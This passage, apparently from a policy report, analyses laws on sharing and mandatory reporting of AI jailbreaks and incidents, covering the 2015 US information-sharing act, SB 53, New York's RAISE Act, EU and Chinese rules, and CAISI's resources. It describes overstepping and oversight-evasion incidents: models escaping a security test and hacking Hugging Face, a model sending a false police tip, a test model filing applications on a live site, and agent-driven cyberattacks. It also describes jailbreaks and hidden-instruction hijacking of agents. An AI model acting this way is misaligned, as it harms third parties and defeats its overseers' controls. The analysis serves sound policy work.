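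The missing immunity may not matter much, because it would cover only the sharing itself. It would stop a user from suing because their conversation appeared in a report, or a business partner from suing over the release of confidential data. A company that found the jailbreak in its own tests has little to fear from such suits. If an attacker used the jailbreak against a hospital, the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence, whichever agency had received the report. The act doesn't obviously keep the developer's own records out of that case. The act therefore does little about the fear Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, that acknowledging a jailbreak creates evidence for a plaintiff.

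The act creates no duty for a company to do anything about a warning it receives, but it leaves ordinary negligence law in place. If Google ignored a jailbreak that Anthropic had sent it, and an attacker later used it on Gemini, a victim could argue that Google should have acted.

### Can a regulator use it?

On paper, the act protects companies quite well from regulators. No federal, state or local government may use an indicator that a company shared with the federal government "to regulate, including an enforcement action", the lawful activities of any company. This protects the company whose product has the flaw as well as the one that reported it, even if the report went to CAISI. The main exception lets agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity use indicators to inform new rules on the security of information systems.

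Before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak. If that information was an indicator shared under the act, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce wasn't allowed to base the restrictions on it. The government could have replied that a jailbreak isn't an indicator, or that a casual conversation between executives and officials didn't follow the act's rules. At least five other companies had also called officials, so the government could also have argued that it was relying on other information.

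The last reply points to a serious gap in the act, which limits what officials may do with the indicator they received but not what they may do with the same fact if they learn it another way. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* preserves the government's lawful use of other disclosures, even when they "duplicate or replicate" one made under the act. If Anthropic reports a jailbreak in its own model through CISA and a competitor mentions the same jailbreak to an official the next day, the official may be able to act on the competitor's tip. It is less clear whether an agency that reproduces a reported jailbreak may act on its own test results.

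The act also lets officials use indicators for some purposes beyond cybersecurity, such as responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, or investigating espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Sharing voluntarily does not satisfy any separate legal duty a company has to report an incident.

### Can a journalist obtain it?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Indicators and defensive measures are exempt, and the agency must withhold them "without discretion", so an official can't decide that the public interest in a jailbreak outweighs the company's wish for secrecy. The exemption also applies under state and local records laws, whether or not the company used the DHS channel.

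A company doesn't forfeit trade secret protection by sharing an indicator with the government. If the company marks the material as proprietary, the government must treat it that way. A lawyer would therefore want every report marked, including informal ones.

However, the act covers only information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or vulnerability, so much of what testers receive isn't an indicator. In an example from Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice guidance, the traces an attacker left on a hacked computer may qualify, but the entire contents of its hard drive probably don't. By the same reasoning, a prompt that defeats a safeguard might qualify, but a version of the model without safeguards wouldn't, nor would most of the internal policy guidance that OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers in 2025. If OpenAI gave CAISI such material, it would have to rely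 on its agreement with CAISI and on FOIA's ordinary exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

That ordinary exemption would probably protect a working jailbreak too, but with less certainty, because the agency, and possibly a court, would have to decide whether the jailbreak met the exemption's conditions. The 2015 act therefore answers Meserole's question about when the government might have to publish what companies volunteer, but only for indicators.

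A company might also seek protection under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which covers some security information that companies voluntarily give the government. The company would have to connect the jailbreak to the security of critical infrastructure. That may be possible if the jailbreak helps attackers break into power companies, but AI itself isn't one of the designated critical infrastructure sectors.

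### Is talking to competitors collusion?

Competition law is aimed mainly at competitors who agree on prices or divide up customers. The 2015 act exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another investigate or prevent an attack. Companies have some reassurance even without the exemption, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

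The exemption doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists, price information or "information regarding future competitive planning". These limits cause few problems for sharing a jailbreak of a released model, but they matter more for the other information that members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange.

For example, if Google tells OpenAI that an unreleased Google model can plan a complex cyberattack, OpenAI can prepare its own safeguards. But Google has also revealed how good its next product is, which looks much like competitive planning. If the information doesn't describe an attack or vulnerability, and it may not, it isn't an indicator and the antitrust exemption doesn't apply. Sharing it may still be legal, since antitrust law doesn't forbid every conversation between competitors, but the FMF has to rely on its own rules to keep the discussion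 lawful.

Sharing information about distillation raises an even harder antitrust question. The accounts that developers catch copying their models are also, in a sense, customers, so if all the developers agreed to block them, a blocked company could call it a boycott. The developers could reply that blocking them is ordinary security work because the accounts are fraudulent and often use jailbreaks. That argument is reasonable, but Bloomberg found that the developers limited what they shared about distillation while the antitrust position was uncertain, which is understandable given the risk.

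### Whether a jailbreak counts

The act's protections depend on how it defines its terms. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an indicator may describe "a method of defeating a security control" or "a security vulnerability", among other things. The law defines a vulnerability by whether it could help someone defeat a security control, so the scope of both terms depends mostly on what counts as a security control. Security controls are the "management, operational, and technical controls" that protect an information system, or its information, against unauthorised attempts to harm its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

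The legal protection clearly covers sharing information about the theft of model weights, because copying weights from a company's servers without permission harms the confidentiality of information on those servers. The company can share the thief's IP addresses, how the thief got in, and a description of what the thief took.

The act's wording fits a hijacked agent almost as well. If hidden instructions on a web page make an agent send the user's emails to an attacker, the emails are no longer confidential. The act also lists, as one kind of indicator, a way of getting a legitimate user to "unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control". That describes someone who sends an agent to a page with hidden instructions, although Congress was probably thinking of people who click on malicious links.

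Jailbreaks are harder, because it is unclear whether a safeguard on a model's outputs is a security control at all.

On a narrow reading, the definition of a cyber threat indicator doesn't cover a jailbreak, because the safeguard it defeats only limits what a user gets out of the model. Someone who jailbreaks Claude already had permission to use it, and hasn't read another customer's data, altered the model or knocked it offline. Guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice quotes a Senate report saying that the definition covered techniques and malware "used by malicious actors to compromise the computer networks of their victims". A jailbreak may help someone write the malware, but it doesn't itself break into the victim's network. None of the guidance's nine examples of indicators involves an AI model.

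The act's definition of a "cybersecurity threat" also gives some support to the narrow reading, because it excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service. Many jailbreaks only violate those terms, at least until someone uses the output.

The broad reading relies on the word "an". A security control must protect "an information system", and the definition doesn't require this to be the system on which the control runs. Anthropic's cyber classifier is a technical control that exists largely to stop people from using Claude to attack other people's computers, including those of hospitals and banks. On this reading, it protects information systems against unauthorised attacks, so a jailbreak that gets past it is a method of defeating a security control.

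The exclusion for terms of service is also less of an obstacle than it looks. It applies to threats, but an indicator can simply describe a vulnerability, and under the guidance a vulnerability doesn't need to have harmed anything. Also, someone who uses a jailbreak to break into a bank has done much more than violate Anthropic's terms.

The broad reading seems better for cyber jailbreaks because it follows the act's wording and fits the act's purpose of getting warnings to people who can prevent attacks. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "security control", and a court might not accept it.

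Official guidance slightly supports the same reading but doesn't settle the matter. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says that AI-related information is covered if it meets the act's definitions, which offers little help. Its reporting checklist is more informative because it includes the "adversarial prompt" and the part of the model's response that shows the attack worked. CISA evidently expects to receive prompts, but the request would make as much sense for hijacked agents as for jailbreaks.

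Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he said the act would benefit from an update, for instance to cover distillation attacks. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* doesn't discuss jailbreaks, and advises companies that are unsure whether they are protected to consult a lawyer.

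A company has a stronger claim to legal protection if it reports the model's output as well as the prompt. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the description of that flaw is clearly an indicator, whether or not the jailbreak itself is one. Amazon's report on Fable 5 might have qualified partly for this reason, although the flaws it described were already known or deliberately planted.

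The argument that helps with cyber jailbreaks doesn't work for biological ones, because a classifier that blocks questions about spreading a virus protects people rather than computers. The company would have to argue instead that the model is itself the information system, and that a jailbreak harms its integrity by making it do what its developer has forbidden. That argument is too broad, because it would also mean that anyone who tricks a chatbot into swearing has defeated a security control.

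The act mentions weapons of mass destruction only when it lists what officials may do with an indicator they already have. In its fact sheet, CISA excludes risks to human life and health from its AI playbook and tells companies to handle them through other procedures. A company that reports a biological jailbreak to CAISI should therefore assume that none of the act's protections apply. Governments particularly want to hear about these jailbreaks, so this is probably the act's most important gap for frontier AI.

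Fixes follow the same pattern. A classifier that blocks a cyber jailbreak could count as a defensive measure, so a company could share it with competitors under the antitrust exemption. The classifier for nuclear questions that Anthropic offered to share through the FMF probably wouldn't qualify as one, because it doesn't protect an information system.

### What a contract can replace

Where the act doesn't apply, companies can arrange some protection themselves. Wiley Rein suggests that Gold Eagle's participants look for protection in the terms of participation or other government policies, and notes that private programmes may set confidentiality rules by contract. For a biological jailbreak, an agreement could limit who at CAISI sees the prompt, restrict its use to testing and require CAISI to delete it afterwards.

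A contract binds only its signatories, so CAISI can promise not to publish a jailbreak, but it cannot guarantee that a court will accept its position on FOIA or that a third party will not sue. Two competitors cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law by contract, and a contract with CAISI is unlikely to stop another part of the Commerce Department from imposing export controls. Companies may also be unable to enforce the promises CAISI does make. The first agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor were non-binding, so it is doubtful that either company could have enforced a promise of confidentiality in them.

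Contracts can also restrict sharing. The 2015 act overrides conflicting laws but not private agreements, and a company that receives an indicator must respect any lawful restrictions the sender attached. If the FMF's agreement prevents Google from passing Anthropic's jailbreak to CAISI, the act doesn't release Google from that agreement. It doesn't release researchers from non-disclosure agreements either. Congress could have let people report serious flaws to the government despite such agreements, but that would have made companies more reluctant to share with one another.

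### Group advice and the end of CIPAC

The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, balance their membership and keep public records. One company reporting a jailbreak isn't an advisory committee, but the law might apply if CAISI asked the FMF's members to agree on which jailbreaks the government should treat as emergencies. A public meeting would be a bad place to discuss working jailbreaks.

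For almost 20 years, operators of critical infrastructure avoided this problem through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Congress had let DHS set up advisory bodies exempt from the advisory committee law, and CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) cites that power as part of CIPAC's legal basis. Under CIPAC, councils from 16 sectors could meet officials privately and at short notice.

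Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ended CIPAC in March 2025. According to a former CISA official writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, the councils could no longer advise the government as a group without triggering the rules CIPAC had exempted them from. Other forums survived, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, but they weren't standing councils where a whole sector could agree on its advice.

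On 1 July 2026, DHS announced a replacement for CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it has four types of council and an initial term of two years, which the secretary may extend. DHS created ANCHOR-CI under Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, as it did CIPAC, so its exemption from the advisory committee law looks about as strong as CIPAC's.

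But companies have little reason to think that ANCHOR-CI is permanent, since a secretary can abolish such a body with a notice, as happened to CIPAC. CISA's director can now approve or remove any member of the sector councils, so a company that criticised the government might worry about its seat. ANCHOR-CI's exemption, like CIPAC's, doesn't extend to FOIA, although the former official says many people think it does. A developer that described a jailbreak to an ANCHOR-CI council would still need the 2015 act, or one of FOIA's own exemptions, to keep the record from a journalist.

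ANCHOR-CI could suit AI developers better than CIPAC did. CIPAC had a council for each designated sector, which left no obvious place for AI. ANCHOR-CI can also have councils on cross-sector problems, and the former official suggests AI threats as a possible subject. The exemption belongs to DHS, so Commerce couldn't use it to create a similar council for CAISI, though CAISI's staff could presumably attend DHS's.

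### An act that keeps expiring

Congress originally gave the 2015 act ten years. Since then it has survived on short extensions:

- **30 September 2025:** the original term ended, and the act lapsed during a government shutdown.
- **Late 2025:** Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 as part of the deal to reopen the government.
- **3 February 2026:** after another brief lapse, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. It was retroactive to the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
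- **September 2026:** Congress extended it again, to 11 December 2026.

None of these extensions seems to have changed the definitions. The February extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

If the act lapses, whatever a company shared while it was in force stays protected. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the lapse of October 2025 appeared to have a limited effect on sharing, and Daniel hasn't seen much change either. Banks and power companies had been exchanging warnings for years, and they had contracts and habits to rely on.

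Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That is a bigger problem for AI, where many sharing arrangements are new. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse in the law would put Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk". The associations were lobbying for renewal and had reason to make the danger sound serious, but they attributed the point to the administration.

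The act has broad support in both parties. The main obstacle to renewing it has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The concern goes back to contacts between the agency CISA and those companies under President Biden over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency, since both are called CISA. Paul's amendment addresses a real question about government power, but the act is an odd place for it because the act doesn't let officials demand anything from a company.

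Supporters have tried to bypass the committee through the House's annual defence bill, Section 1706 of which would renew the act through 2035. The section would also define AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version because of disagreements over military action in Iran and the size of the budget. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep Section 1706 in the final text.

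Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending. Negotiators were still working on a compromise as the 11 December deadline approached. If they fail, Congress will need another short extension to prevent a lapse.

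Renewal should become politically easier on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees and Paul loses the chair. Peters is retiring, so someone else will have to lead the effort. Congress could again make a late renewal retroactive, but a company's lawyers couldn't count on that during the gap.

A definition of AI won't necessarily help with jailbreaks, because the doubt is over what counts as a security control. If Congress renewed the act through 2035 without changing its wording, companies could remain unsure for another nine years whether they may safely report a jailbreak. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current act, to give Congress time to add the new kinds of information that companies will need to share. For frontier models, the most useful change would be to state that a safeguard against serious misuse counts as a security control, including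 when the danger is a biological weapon. Letting companies report directly to CAISI with full immunity would also help, but only once the act clearly covers what they are reporting.

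## Reporting that the law requires

The 2015 information-sharing act makes it safer for companies to report flaws but does not require them to. Laws in California, New York, the European Union and China require reporting in some cases, but most apply only after an attack or serious harm has occurred.

Suppose a company's testers find a universal jailbreak that gets biological weapons advice from its newest model. The company has no fix yet and no sign that anyone has used the jailbreak. No American or European law clearly requires the company to report the jailbreak to a government as an incident. China's rule might require a report, if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

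| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 | Must the company report the unused jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
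| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force | Not as an incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for a first warning | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 | No |
| China's 2021 rule | 48 hours | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | In force | Unclear |

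### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
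- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

The unused jailbreak isn't a critical safety incident because it hasn't harmed anyone. Only the fourth trigger can apply without harm, and it concerns a model that deceives its developer, not a user who deceives the model, as happens in a jailbreak.

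A thief could also copy the weights of a company's best model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. According to a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, California's law counts cyberattacks towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the EU's code of practice covers cyber offence more generally. A criminal who jailbroke a model and directed it throughout an attack on a bank might therefore cause no reportable incident in California, however much damage the attack did.

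SB 53 is stricter than the companies' severity scales in one respect. It disregards dangerous information only if the information is already publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". If one jailbreak worked on five companies' models, no company could discount the information its own model gave out because the other four models gave it out too.

The law could also expose the jailbreak indirectly. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company would risk breaking it by announcing that its biological safeguards had never failed. It also protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, they may tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, even if their contracts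 forbid it. The law doesn't give this right to outside researchers who signed a non-disclosure agreement to join a bug bounty.

Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the state may pass them to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't limit how regulators use the reports, whereas the 2015 act limits how they use threat indicators. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

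In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the incident was serious, California said it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, as Pho (2026) describes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. They would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI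 kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting".

These changes would probably cover another Hugging Face case. They may not cover the unused jailbreak, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants, which isn't loss of control in the usual sense.

### New York's RAISE Act

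According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with SB 53 and gave the Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules and enforce them. Because the two laws share key definitions, the unused jailbreak probably falls outside both.

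New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which describes the agreed changes before they became law, says the 72 hours start when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company could therefore gain time by being slow to make that determination, unless the department's rules prevent it.

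Neither New York nor California requires much technical detail. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's reporting form must cover the date of the event, why it qualifies for reporting, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California requires the same four things. Even if someone used a jailbreak to build a weapon, the company could comply without giving officials the prompt they would need to test other companies' models.

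### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't cancel either state's law by itself. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress hasn't passed a general AI law that would preempt it.

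*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER bill, which would combine federal incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency authority. The bill would override state law in only three functions, while the bill it grew out of had a blanket override.

To avoid duplicate reports, SB 53 also lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer may then follow instead. Such federal standards could replace California's in practice without a dispute over preemption.

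The Trump administration has also begun to demand reports from developers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. In response, the White House's AI task force said that developers must report incidents involving their models. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement didn't specify how the government would check compliance. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, later said the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027, so the October demand looks more like political pressure than a settled legal duty.

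*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the same month. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. It also covers near misses. But an attack directed by an adversary doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident, which seems to exclude jailbreaks. The White House task force is looking at jailbreaks too, but in October it was still designing its reporting process. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies for now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

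### Two European laws

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines. Officials who receive reports must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

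A serious incident occurs when an AI system causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this definition fits frontier models poorly because it focuses on AI systems, which are finished products, rather than the models inside them.

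The Commission has partly closed the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The guidelines matter because only the Commission enforces these rules.

The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, and adds reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

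An unused jailbreak has caused neither harm nor a breach, so it isn't a serious incident. The AI Office could still learn of it under the code, because signatories must update the safety report they file on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons advice could well meet that test, but the company is the first to judge whether it does.

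The EU's system worked better than California's in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI notified EU authorities. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A jailbreak that no attacker has used doesn't qualify, because the duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Even a jailbreak that has been used might not qualify, since a model available only through a website may not be a "product" under the act. Hidden instructions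 that hijack an agent installed on someone's computer are much more likely to qualify.

The same trigger applies to software vulnerabilities that AI discovers. If Claude finds a flaw in a router, the router's maker doesn't have to tell the authorities until someone exploits it. The maker may report earlier, and under the act, merely notifying the authorities doesn't increase its liability.

In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that even this narrow duty would let governments accumulate information about unfixed flaws, which governments could misuse for surveillance or hackers could steal. The final act lets the team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries if security reasons justify the delay.

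### China's 48-hour rule

China's rule, in force since 1 September 2021, is the only one of the five that applies to a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it. Companies that supply network products in China must report any vulnerability in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if no fix exists. The rule also forbids passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

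A Chinese developer that found the jailbreak in its own model would have to decide whether it was a vulnerability in this sense. The rule's drafters were thinking of ordinary hardware and software. DeepSeek didn't regard a jailbreak as an architectural flaw in 2025, and a company that takes that view might conclude that it has nothing to report.

In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that reports made under China's rule reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* said that China-based groups had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. Microsoft inferred the link from timing and didn't trace a particular report to a particular attack. Still, the two findings together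 give companies good reason to worry about compulsory reports of unfixed flaws. The same worry applies elsewhere, because other governments also have agencies that both defend networks and break into foreign ones.

Log4Shell shows how such a rule can affect voluntary disclosure. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found the flaw in November 2021 and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The Chinese ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry, even though Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should report a flaw to the ministry at least as quickly as to the product's maker.

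### Whether duties discourage candour

The Frontier Model Forum fears that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. It also argues that broad definitions would give officials too many minor reports to handle, and that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports when companies haven't had time to find the cause. SB 53 largely avoids the deadline problem because it requires only a short statement at first and lets the company amend its report later.

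Fear of how others will use a report is harder to remove. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a regulator or prosecutor as well as a plaintiff. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, which may reinforce this fear. But OpenAI couldn't have relied on silence to protect it in the Hugging Face case, because the victim could have disclosed the attack.

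Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. These changes would keep the duty to report but weaken the incentive to evade it.

Supporters of compulsory reporting reply that a voluntary scheme misses whatever companies would rather hide. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI agents had breached, and the developers themselves. This gives both sides some support, since existing duties didn't reliably reveal the incidents, but some developers disclosed them voluntarily.

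Some companies also don't know about the incidents they have to report. According to Matias and Zhang, other developers found similar incidents only after OpenAI's became known. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic didn't notice until late September. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company little reason to look harder for incidents. OpenAI has asked California to require companies to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would address the problem better than a shorter deadline.

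Aviation offers some evidence for voluntary reporting. According to *AI incident reporting*, anyone can confidentially report a near miss to NASA, which is independent of the aviation regulator, and aviation workers who do so usually get limited immunity. But the person reporting is often a pilot or mechanic with little to lose once protected, whereas an AI company could still lose customers. Airlines also have to report accidents, so aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports alone. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI.

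GovAI proposes making near misses reportable and testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. If lawmakers counted an unused universal jailbreak as a near miss, they could limit the reporting duty to the most dangerous kinds, such as those that get a model to help with biological weapons. Officials would then receive few enough reports to read them all, which would largely answer the Frontier Model Forum's objection about volume. Companies would still fear punishment. After the Fable 5 suspension, a company would want the safe harbour to bind both the agency that receives the report and the Commerce Department, which can restrict its model.

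## Agency capacity, conflicting duties and the dispute over who should lead

Even if a safe harbour persuades a company to report a jailbreak, someone in government still has to test it, decide who needs to know and keep it secret in the meantime. The American agencies that would do this are short of money and people, and one of them, the NSA, also exploits flaws in other countries' systems. The government has also spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies whose reports it most needs. Proposals for who should run the exchange differ largely in how they deal with these problems.

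### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI employs the government's main specialists in testing frontier models. By October 2026, the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, almost six to one, because it also counts part of a federal loan that brings CAISI's funds to about $15 million. By its count, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

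The gap may affect what each body finds. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and its attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 is good evidence that they can find vulnerabilities, but a small team can attack only a few models at once.

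The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The estimate allows roughly $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. A limited version of CAISI, at $26 million, could run basic tests on new models but would have little involvement in the AI-ISAC, the government's delayed hub for AI security warnings. Only the full version would have enough staff to help set up the hub and analyse the reports it received.

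IFP budgets computing power at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million of the $84 million. That may be too little to measure everything the newest models can do, but it is probably enough to check jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models would likely cost more than $14,000, and checking a known one should cost much less. Anthropic has also promised computing power for government tests.

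Expert staff are harder to get. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for temporary "tours of duty", which seems realistic, but testers who expect to work for a developer afterwards may be reluctant to embarrass it.

CAISI will probably get more money, but far less than IFP recommends. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a House bill that would write CAISI into law provides $20 million a year. Either sum would leave CAISI with between a quarter and a third of IFP's full estimate. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount. FedScoop reports that Obernolte said nobody could yet know the exact figure, while Transformer's sources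 blame a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI also has a leadership problem that more money wouldn't solve. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

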